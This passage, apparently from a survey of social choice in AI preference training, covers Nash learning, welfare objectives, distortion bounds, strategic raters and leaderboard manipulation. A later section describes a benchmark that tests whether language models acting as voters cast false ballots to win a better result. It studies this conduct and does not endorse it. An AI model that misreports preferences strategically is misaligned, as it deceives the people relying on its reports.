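The result for the cycle is less convincing. The RLHF run had no penalty for drift, so even a tiny difference between the three fitted scores could push the policy to a single colour. The self-play run's settings encouraged varied output, and a tenth of each training batch consisted of colours drawn uniformly at random, both of which helped it reach an even split. An uneven cycle, such as the one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, would test the method better, because encouraging variety alone would not produce the right answer.

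The self-play run also took the share of people who preferred each colour from a table, so it did not need a trained preference model. The experiment therefore shows that the training procedure can find a known equilibrium among three words, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn real people's preferences over long responses.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies that used a dataset of human judgements about summaries. Munos and colleagues found that preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did, and that their Nash-trained policy beat an RLHF baseline. Calandriello and colleagues (2024) got better results than RLHF with a related method. Both studies used a more realistic task than naming a colour, but a language model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries. They measured how often one policy beat another, which Nash learning trains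 for, but not whether a policy spreads its answers over a cycle.

### When the equilibrium is mixed

An equilibrium is mixed if it gives more than one response a positive probability. Liu and colleagues prove that if no two responses are tied and the penalty is negligible, the equilibrium is mixed exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A cycle does not guarantee a mixed equilibrium, because a response outside the cycle may beat all its members and be chosen with probability 1.

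A mixed equilibrium must include at least three responses. If it included only two, one of them would beat the other, and an opponent who always played the better one would win on average. Every response in the mixture must also belong to the top set, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. Some members of the top set may have zero probability. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth zero.

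Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences, because its equilibrium is mixed when there is no Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely when a small panel ranks very many responses. But a mixed equilibrium can still ignore a large minority. Suppose 40% of raters rank D first and the other 60% rank it last, while both groups divide evenly among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB for the other three responses, which creates a majority cycle. The equilibrium then gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and D a probability of zero.

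The mixture may also contain few alternatives. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations in which maximal lotteries included fewer than four alternatives on average, with up to 30 to choose from. They also report simulations of 15 voters with preferences of a kind common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three alternatives and in 59% with 50. The three or four responses in a mixture could also be paraphrases of the same answer, which would make the policy random but not usefully diverse.

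### Arbitrary draws, bare majorities and strength of preference

If a prompt leads to a cycle, two users who ask the same question can get different answers. Whichever response is drawn, a majority would have preferred another. If the rule draws B in the example with 12 raters, seven of them would have preferred A. Brandl and colleagues reply that the rule randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, and that any fixed choice would then be arbitrary too. They think people would accept lotteries more readily for small, repeated decisions, such as where colleagues eat lunch, than for a presidential election.

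The fairness of a lottery is a good defence of using one when many people ask for something like a poem, since over many draws each response appears about as often as its assigned probability implies. The defence is weaker for someone asking once about a medical treatment. If the disagreement is about values, the developer could make a single draw and give everyone the same answer, which would keep the choice fair in advance and consistent afterwards. If the question has a correct answer, the cycle probably comes from raters' errors, and the developer should look for the answer most likely to be right instead of drawing one.

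The opposite complaint applies when there is no cycle, because a response with 51% support against a single rival gets probability 1 and the other 49% of raters have no influence on the output. An alternative is random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and gives that rater's favourite response. In the colour example, it would give blue 60% of the time and red 40%.

One reply is that the majority's choice satisfies more people on average. If 60% prefer one of two responses, always giving that response satisfies 60% of them, while splitting the output 60–40 satisfies 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Random dictatorship also gives some probability to every rater's favourite, so if 1% of raters want a harmful answer, the model gives one 1% of the time. Both are strong arguments against randomising on a single prompt, but neither addresses the problem of a minority that loses in the same way on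 every prompt. Penalising drift from the starting model reduces the majority's advantage, but it does so by pulling the policy towards that model, which may not reflect the minority's views either.

Maximal lotteries also ignore how strongly people feel, as all rules based on comparisons do to some degree. But if raters choose more consistently when they care more, the share who prefer one option to another carries some information about strength of feeling. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that under one standard model of such choices, maximal lotteries have close to the best worst-case welfare guarantee that comparisons allow. This is a good defence only if the developer cannot also ask raters how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum used hypothetical payments to ask raters this directly.

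## Welfare objectives and what comparisons can reveal

Taking strength of preference into account requires utilities, which measure how much each rater values each response, and an objective that combines them into one number for the group. Utilitarian welfare is the average utility. Maximin uses only the lowest utility, that of the worst-off rater. Nash welfare is the product of the utilities, which ranks responses the same way as the average of the utilities' logarithms.

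Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a divisive one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. With two raters, the objectives give these values:

| Objective | Worth 2 to both | Worth 3 and 1 | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (average) | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Maximin (lowest) | 2 | 1 | Worth 2 to both |
| Nash (product) | 4 | 3 | Worth 2 to both |

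The objectives differ in how much one rater must gain to make up for leaving the other at 1. Utilitarian welfare favours the divisive response when the better-off rater gets more than 3, Nash welfare favours it when that rater gets more than 4, and maximin never favours it.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) also considers the average utility minus α times the standard deviation, where a larger α penalises inequality more. This penalty can outweigh a preference that all raters share. At α = 1.2, the divisive response scores 0.8 and a response worth 0.9 to everyone scores 0.9, although both raters prefer the divisive one.

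### Comparing utilities between people

These objectives all compare one person's utilities with another's, but a person's choices don't determine the scale of their utilities. Suppose rater 1 gets a utility of 3 from the divisive response and rater 2 gets 1. We can double all of rater 1's utilities, or add 10 to all of rater 2's, without changing which response either rater prefers.

| Objective | Original numbers | Rater 1's doubled | 10 added to rater 2's |
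|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Tie | Divisive response | Tie |
| Maximin | Equal response | Equal response | Divisive response |
| Nash | Equal response | Equal response | Divisive response |

Utilitarian welfare needs a common unit but not a common zero. Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero for each rater but no common unit. Maximin needs both a common unit and a common zero, since doubling rater 2's numbers instead would have produced a tie.

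The harder problem for a developer who has only comparisons is that they don't determine where zero lies on each group's utility scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choices depend on differences between utilities, so adding a constant to one group's utilities leaves every choice probability the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' utilities ranks responses the same way for all utilities that fit the data. This rules out maximin and Nash welfare unless the developer adds a convention for what counts as zero.

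The Bradley-Terry model does supply a unit: when two responses' scores differ by 1, a rater picks the better one 73% of the time. But using the same unit for everyone assumes that people who choose equally consistently also care equally. A careful rater with mild preferences would appear to care more than a careless rater with strong ones.

### Why pairwise votes do not reveal average utility

Even if everyone's utility is measured in the same unit, the share of votes for a response does not determine its average utility. Suppose a third of raters prefer the first of two responses by 4 units, and the rest prefer the second by 1.05 units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks the first response 98.2% of the time and the second group picks it 25.9% of the time. Overall, the first response gets 50% of the votes, as it would if every rater were indifferent, but its average advantage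 is (4 − 2 × 1.05)/3, or 0.63 units.

The vote can also select the response that is worse on average. If the larger group preferred the second response by 1.2 units, that response would win with 52% of the votes, although the first would be better by an average of 0.53 units.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. The first group already picks its favourite almost every time, so its votes can hardly show a stronger preference. Raising its gap from 4 to 8 would triple the average advantage to 1.97 but add only 0.6 points to the vote share. If the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the utility gap, we could calculate the average gap exactly from the vote share. Halpern and colleagues note that no other relationship allows this in general.

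More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the calculation already uses the true vote shares. Unlike the problem Whitfill and Slocum identified, this one arises even with a single prompt, when the developer pools the votes of people who disagree.

### Distortion

A rule that cannot find the best response might still find one nearly as good. Distortion measures how far the rule can fall short, as the worst-case ratio between the highest achievable average utility and the average utility of the response the rule picks. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the highest average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of it.

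Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the idea of distortion in 2006 for voters who always choose the option they value more. These votes don't directly show how strongly voters prefer one option to another, so the guarantees are poor. The Borda count has infinite distortion in this setting, and the distortion of even the best randomised rule increases with the number of options.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get much better guarantees by assuming that raters make Bradley-Terry errors, which are more common when a choice matters less to them. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rater prefers y to z with probability

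σ(η × (u(y) − u(z)))

where u is the rater's utility and σ is the logistic function. The temperature parameter η determines how consistently people choose. At η = 0 they toss a coin, and at very high η they always pick the response they value more. If a rater would choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, η is log 99, or about 4.6.

With unlimited comparisons, the maximal lottery has a distortion of exactly

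d(η) = (η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

If each rater makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a lower distortion than this when there are many responses. Borda's distortion is at most d(η)². For large η, it is at least about η, which is twice the maximal lottery's distortion.

| Chance of picking the worst over the best | η | Maximal lottery | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
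| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantees are better when raters make more mistakes, because the mistakes reveal strength of preference.

The formula for d(η) measures how much the flattening of the logistic curve can mislead a rule. At η = 4.6, a rater with the largest possible gap of 1 picks their favourite 99% of the time, 49 points above a coin flip. A rater with a gap of 0.01 is only 1.15 points above a coin flip, but a hundred such raters together add 115 points. The hundred raters have the same total utility at stake as the single rater, but their preferences count for 2.34 times as much in the vote.

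Gölz and colleagues use this difference to prove the lower bound. Suppose 10.5% of raters value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.05. At η = 4.6, raters split 50–50 on every pair of responses. The special response is worth 0.105 on average and each of the others 0.045, but no rule can identify the special response from these comparisons, and with many responses a guess will almost always be wrong.

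The maximal lottery matches the lower bound because it gets at least half the expected vote against every alternative, including the response with the highest average utility, and two options that split the vote evenly can differ in average utility by a factor of at most d(η). The Borda winner might lose to that response head to head, because it is only guaranteed to do at least as well as that response against the developer's mix of opponents. The flattened curve can distort this indirect comparison twice, which squares the factor.

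If each rater makes several comparisons, a rule could look for patterns within a single rater's answers. The lower bound then covers only rules, such as Borda and maximal lotteries, that give little or no probability to a response that loses every head-to-head vote.

Gölz and colleagues call a worst-case distortion of 2.34 quite reasonable. That judgement depends on where the utility scale places zero, because distortion is a ratio of utilities. If every rater valued even the worst response at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, no rule could have a distortion above 2.

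### How the drift penalty and sampling affect RLHF

The bounds for Borda apply to RLHF only if the policy is free to move to the highest-scoring response. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η when the policy is penalised for drifting from the starting model.

A small version of their construction shows how this happens. Suppose η is 4.6 and the developer draws response C 99% of the time and responses A and B 0.5% of the time each.

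| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 96% of raters | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to 4% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.192 | 0.040 | 0.960 |
| Wins against C | 4.4% | 4.9% | – |

Raters would pick A over B 69% of the time, but the developer almost always has them compare A or B with C instead. B does slightly better against C because of its few enthusiastic supporters, so the reward model scores B above A.

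This mistake would be harmless if the policy could give C, which scores far higher than A or B. But if the starting model almost never gives C and splits its output evenly between A and B, a strong drift penalty keeps C rare. RLHF then shifts the policy towards B, which is worth about a fifth as much as A.

Nash learning, which trains the policy towards a maximal lottery, avoids this problem because it uses the direct comparison between A and B. Its guarantee of d(η), relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model, holds for every starting model and every limit on drift.

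RLHF does even worse if the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently. Its distortion then has no upper limit at any given η. This could matter for Chatbot Arena, which also fits Bradley-Terry scores to votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These results are a good reason to prefer Nash learning in theory, but they don't show that RLHF loses most of the available welfare in practice. The exponential example depends on the developer comparing responses that the starting model almost never gives. Developers often sample them from that model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave RLHF's upper bound in that case as an open problem. The analysis also treats each prompt separately and assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues whose title calls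 RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", so not all theorists share the gloomier view.

### Two comparisons from the same rater

Asking each rater slightly more can recover much of the missing information, though every method relies on assumptions about how people choose.

Ge and colleagues prove that even one comparison per rater can identify the response with the highest average utility. Their proof uses two assumptions absent from the example in which the vote splits 50–50. Each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and everyone's weights have the same overall size. A rater who cares little about the difference between two responses must then care more about some other difference, which the developer can find by asking about other pairs.

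To estimate average utility, the developer picks a random direction, which is a mix of features, and asks a rater to compare two responses that differ in that direction. Over all possible directions, the average of those a rater prefers points towards that rater's own weights, with the same scaling for every rater. Averaging over raters therefore gives the average weights, which are enough to calculate any response's average utility. But the developer must be able to produce a suitable pair of responses for every direction, which is hard when the features are a language model's embeddings.

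A developer who collects only one comparison per rater cannot tell how much people disagree. Suppose half the raters in one population want formal answers and half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. In a second population, people are split evenly over length, and nobody cares about formality. Every comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, so the developer can't tell whether a formal answer would be divisive.

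Two comparisons from the same person can distinguish the two populations. Suppose each rater compares an informal answer with a slightly longer formal one, and then with a slightly shorter formal one. Raters in the first population choose the same style both times, while those in the second choose each style once.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, so a developer could use an objective that penalises inequality. A single graded comparison per rater, which asks whether one response is better by more than some threshold, is also enough for almost any threshold. Many preference datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak. However, threshold questions rely on "much better" meaning the same to everyone. Recovering the full distribution also takes many more raters than recovering the average.

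Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same rater for a more modest purpose, which is to correct DPO. Their method estimates how much the utility gap between two responses varies across raters, and uses the approximation

average of σ(gap) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the 50–50 example, the average gap of 0.63 would lead ordinary DPO to expect 65% of the votes for the first response. The correction lowers this to 46%, much closer to the true 50%. DPO would therefore no longer have to treat an even vote as evidence that the two responses are equally good.

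If raters of every type label every pair, Shirali and colleagues can define a training loss that finds exactly the policy with the highest average utility, apart from the usual penalty for drift. But this loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no loss of this kind, which trains the policy directly, can use the rest. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train a separate reward model for each type and average them.

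### Best-of-three choices

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, ask raters to pick the best of three responses. These three-way votes can distinguish cases that look identical in pairwise votes. Suppose three responses are equally good on average, so every pair splits 50–50. If people's opinions of the three are unrelated, each response is the favourite of a third of the raters. If two are paraphrases that appeal to the same people, the third is the favourite of about half.

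If utilities across the population follow a joint normal distribution, best-of-three choices provably identify both the average utilities and the correlations between them. Knowing the correlations helps a developer predict what someone who liked one response will think of another.

Because the normal distribution is symmetric, it implies that a majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. This excludes the 50–50 example, where a few raters strongly prefer one response and many others slightly prefer the other. The method also can't detect a constant added to all of one person's utilities, so it does not reveal who is worst off.

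### Response times

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the time a rater takes to decide. They rely on the drift-diffusion model, standard in psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. Evidence builds up faster when the utility gap between the options is larger, so the decision is usually quicker. If we ignore the times, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

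In the 50–50 example, this model predicts that raters with a gap of 4 decide in about half the time indifferent raters take, and raters with a gap of 1.05 in about 92% of that time. The developer can therefore use decision times to distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one, even with one anonymous choice from each rater.

The estimator of the average gap counts each choice as plus or minus a weight that depends on its response time, then averages these values. For quick decisions, the weight is roughly proportional to the threshold divided by the response time. Echenique and colleagues prove that this average equals the true average gap in expectation, however much raters disagree. They also show how to estimate the threshold from the response times, mostly from the fastest ones.

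In tests on simulated data and on an existing dataset of people choosing between payments at different times, the method performed about as well as a version given the threshold in advance. A method that used only the choices still had a systematic error.

Choosing between payments is much simpler than judging two long answers from a language model. Raters could easily spend more time reading than deciding, although Echenique and colleagues discuss how to allow for such delays. All raters must also share the same threshold, which again assumes that equally consistent people care equally. A rater who clicks quickly to finish the job would appear to have intense preferences. Still, recording times takes almost no effort, and a developer could check them against raters' own reports of how much they care.

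### Optimising for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF in 2024, arguing that ordinary RLHF can follow a majority and ignore a minority. As Gölz and colleagues describe it, the developer clusters raters by their preferences, fits a reward model to each cluster, and trains the policy to raise the lowest cluster reward. Chidambaram and colleagues also optimise for the worst-off cluster. Others combine the separate reward models with rules chosen for their axiomatic properties. The 2026 objective that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation needs no clusters but protects minorities less strictly.

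A simple case shows how much the objective matters. Suppose 95% of users value response A at 1 and B at 0, the other 5% value A at 0 and B at 1, and the policy can mix the two responses.

| Objective | How often the policy gives A | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Nash | 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.905 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

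Nash welfare divides the output in proportion to the size of each group. Maximin ignores group size, so the minority would get B half the time even if it made up 0.1% of users.

Critics object that maximin can let a small group with extreme preferences dictate the outcome. Suppose the difference between A and B matters 100 times as much to the minority as to the majority. If A is worth −100 to the minority and B is worth 0, maximin always gives B, and the 95% of users who prefer A never get it. But if A is worth 0 to the minority and B is worth 100, maximin gives A 99% of the time, because even an occasional B is worth a lot to them. The minority makes the same choices in both cases, so comparisons cannot reveal the zero point that determines whether an extreme group controls the policy or is nearly ignored.

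A developer could set each group's zero at its average reward under the starting model, so that the worst-off group is the one that has gained least from training. But in this example the policy would then stay the same, because any change would make one group worse off.

Utilitarian welfare doesn't avoid the objection either. If the 5% minority's utility gap is 100 times as large as the majority's, the minority outweighs everyone else, and the policy with the highest average utility always gives B. Unlike maximin, though, utilitarian welfare requires a minority of this size to care at least 19 times as much as the majority, and a smaller minority to care even more. Restricting everyone's utilities to the range from 0 to 1 would prevent such extreme gaps, but under maximin the minority would still decide half of the output.

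Maximin also makes the policy depend on the group the developer may know least about. If every rater contributes equally, the 5% minority supplies one comparison for every 19 from the majority, so random errors in its reward model would be roughly four times as large as in the majority's. Underestimating a small group's reward could then change the responses everyone gets.

The objection is therefore strong against maximin as a general rule, especially for matters of taste and very small groups. It is weaker when the worst-off group has a serious need that can be met with little burden on others, as with the low-income students who need information about Pell Grants. Other users lose little by reading an extra paragraph, so even a utilitarian objective would probably favour including it if the developer could measure how much it matters to those students.

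## Misreported votes and gamed leaderboards

The rules so far treat every judgement as honest, but a rater who cares about the result can sometimes do better by giving a false one. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this is true, for at least one rater in some profile, of any rule that always picks a single winner, lets each of at least three responses win under some profile, and is not a dictatorship. Majority voting between two responses doesn't have this problem, because a vote for the response you like less can only help it win.

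### A false ranking in the colour example

In the colour example, the Borda count picks red, although three of the five people rank blue over red over green. Now suppose these three pretend to like red least.

| Rankings submitted | Red | Blue | Green | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 7 | 6 | 2 | Red |
| Blue supporters rank red last | 4 | 6 | 5 | Blue |
| Red supporters also rank green first | 2 | 6 | 7 | Green |

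Each blue supporter who does this moves one point from red to green, so one false ranking produces a tie and two are enough for blue to win.

The tactic can backfire. The red supporters prefer green to blue, so if they expect the tactic, they can put green first (last row). Green then wins, although nobody likes it best and the blue supporters like it least.

Plurality and Copeland pick blue from the honest rankings, and the red supporters can't change that. The theorem implies that both rules can be manipulated in other profiles. Random dictatorship avoids the problem because its winner depends on chance. A rater's ranking matters only if the rule draws that rater, and an honest ranking then gets them their favourite.

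### Strategic raters in preference training

A paid labeller usually has little reason to misreport. They may never use the model, their labels are a small part of the data, and they don't know how others voted. Raters have more reason to misreport when a few people supply most of the feedback, or when an organised group cares about how a model answers political questions. They can do so through pairwise comparisons, without submitting a full ranking. In the colour example, a blue supporter could pick green whenever the developer shows red and green together.

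*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two responses, whose two features we can think of as detail and warmth. Response A has 0.5 units of each, and response B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. Rater 1 values only detail and rater 2 values only warmth. If both report honestly, A is worth 0.5 to each of them and B is worth 0.75 to rater 1 alone, so a utilitarian developer trains the model to give A. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as rater 2 likes it, their ratings of warmth cancel out and the developer trains the model to give B. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5.

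Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single rater exaggerating in this way can destroy nearly all the available welfare under one existing utilitarian method. MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for the worst-off group, can also be manipulated.

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k raters, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare. For example, suppose each of ten raters has a personal favourite worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to all ten. A dictatorship is strategyproof, but it picks one rater's favourite, which is worth 0.1 on average. Random dictatorship does no better, because it also never picks the compromise.

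They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's feature weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the policy on a cautious estimate of the result. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three raters' weights on warmth are −1, 2 and 5, the average and the median are 2. If the third rater claims a weight of 50, the average rises to 17 but the median stays at 2.

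The guarantee needs a strong assumption, which is that the policy can vary each feature independently of the others. It also needs a lot of data. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the data cover the possible policies, the bound on the lost welfare is

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. With 10 features and 1,000 raters, the first term is 0.1, but getting the second term down to 0.1 would take a billion comparisons from each rater. The real loss may be much smaller, since this is only an upper bound.

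A median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If most students don't care whether a chatbot mentions Pell Grants, the median weight on that information is zero, however much it matters to the rest. In ordinary paid labelling, where misreporting is a mostly hypothetical threat, this seems a lot to give up for protection against it.

Auction designers have tried training the auction rule to discourage misreporting, as An and Du describe. The training searches for each participant's most profitable lie and penalises the rule for allowing it. A weak search can miss that lie, so a rule may look safe in training and then fail against a participant who finds it.

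### Language models as voters

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models can find false ballots that get a voter a better result. It has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates. The model controls one voter, and the prompt gives it that voter's true preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties.

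One of their examples is a smaller plurality election with three voters. One voter puts A first, another puts B first, and the model's voter ranks C first, B second and A last. Ties go to A, so if the model's voter honestly votes for C, the result is a three-way tie and A wins. Voting for B instead makes B win, which the voter prefers to A.

The benchmark covers plurality, Borda, Copeland, approval voting (where each voter approves any number of candidates) and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. A program checks every possible ballot to determine whether a voter could gain by misreporting their preferences. This is possible in exactly half of the elections.

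The prompt has four versions. One asks for an honest ballot, one asks for the best possible winner, one says honest voting is important for collective decisions, and one tells the model it is an expert in social choice. The plan is to test four models, which would give 9,600 responses.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues name no models and report only baseline results, so we don't yet know from their benchmark how often models find a false ballot that gets them a better outcome, or whether an appeal to honesty stops them. When such a ballot exists, a random ballot is one 22% of the time overall, ranging from 13% under Borda to 30% under instant-runoff voting. A model would have to beat these rates to show any skill.

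Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, while instant-runoff voting was hard. The networks were not language models, but the result suggests that a voting rule isn't necessarily safe just because random ballots rarely manipulate it successfully.

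A developer who runs a panel of model judges can remove much of the opportunity by not showing them each other's votes.

### How leaderboards score models

Companies have a much clearer motive to game public leaderboards, because a high rank brings attention and customers. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie.

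The leaderboard fits Bradley-Terry scores to these votes, giving each model one score across all prompts. A win counts as two wins, and a tie as one win and one loss. The operators then rescale the scores, which doesn't change the ranking. Fitting scores is fairer than comparing raw win rates, because models face different opponents and beating a strong one should count for more.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm the change.

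| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes removed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, both removed votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because a model that loses to an opponent it had a 95% chance of beating falls 0.95 wins below its predicted total, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equally strong one.

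The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two models competing for first place were successive previews of GPT-4 Turbo, and removing exactly the right votes can change the winner of any close contest. Huang and colleagues found the same sensitivity in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. MT-bench was more robust, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, although it also compared only six models. A narrow lead at the top of a leaderboard is therefore very weak evidence that the leading model is better.

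Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. Min and colleagues (2025, cited in Huang and colleagues) showed that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top rankings on Chatbot Arena. Keeping the models anonymous offers limited protection. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker can accurately identify which model wrote a response. They recommend logins, limits on how often someone can vote, and checks for suspicious voting.

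Careless voting can also change rankings. In a case study by a different Zhao and colleagues (2025), replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Perlitz and colleagues (2024) showed that a company can game a leaderboard that averages win rates by adding slightly worse near-copies of its own model for it to beat. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) extends the method of Huang and colleagues from removing votes to other small changes in the data.

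### Testing many variants

A company can also improve its rank without manipulating votes, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let companies do this. The paper counted 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

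A company that picks the highest of several scores benefits from luck. If it submits 27 identical models and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

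Arena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score exploits this noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. By the calculation above, picking the highest score among 50 identical models would produce an 11-point gain if each score had a standard error of about 5 points.

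Arena's estimate is more believable for the part of the gain that comes from luck. But variants also differ in ways that voters notice. Arena thinks it's good that testing helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies find the model that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best for other purposes. They found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model as the judge, so it doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

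Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the study's contributors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to about three private variants at a time. Arena answered that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit variants if there was capacity. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena planned to label its new model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The label would warn readers when the bias is largest, but it would not apply to a company that tested ten variants.

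### Do different rules rank models differently?

Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, applied 72 ranking methods, including Borda, Copeland and Bradley-Terry, to the same results. The results came from 20 models, which had each attempted every question 80 times in four 30-question maths contests. Hariri and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare each method's ranking with a ranking by average accuracy. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

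The average τ was between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the contest. With 20 models, this corresponds to about 5 to 7 of the 190 pairs of models being reversed. Between 19 and 34 methods reproduced the accuracy ranking exactly. The lowest values, from 0.68 to 0.79, came from a few less common voting rules and methods that weight questions by difficulty.

The number of attempts mattered more than the choice among most methods. With one attempt per question, even the method closest to the full accuracy ranking reached an average τ of only 0.78 to 0.86.

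However, the rules' rankings differ little when answers are marked only right or wrong. Suppose two models attempt the same questions, and a model wins a question when it is right and the other is wrong. The difference between their wins then equals the difference between their numbers of correct answers. Majorities therefore can't form a cycle, and Borda and Copeland both reproduce the accuracy ranking. Methods that first rank the models on each question can still produce different rankings.

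In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 rank each other's answers and their own, without names attached. They combined the six rankings for each question and measured how closely the combined rankings correlated with the models' overall ranking on Chatbot Arena.

| Rule | Average correlation (Pearson) | Average Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
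| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Instant-runoff | −0.151 | −0.237 |
| Best single judge | 0.313 | 0.291 |

Copeland did better than Borda on one measure and worse on the other, and the correlations varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so these results give no good reason to prefer either method. Only instant-runoff voting did clearly worse. It counts only first places among the remaining candidates, and with six ballots there are very few to count, so its results may depend heavily on how it breaks ties.

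## Whose judgements are counted, and with what weight

The aggregation rules covered so far combine whatever judgements a developer collects, but they don't determine who should give them. Choosing different raters can change the result even when choosing a different rule would not.

Suppose raters compare a casual answer with a formal one, and 70% of those under 45 prefer the casual answer, compared with 30% of those 45 or older. People under 45 make up 70% of the developer's labelling workforce but only 45% of the model's users.

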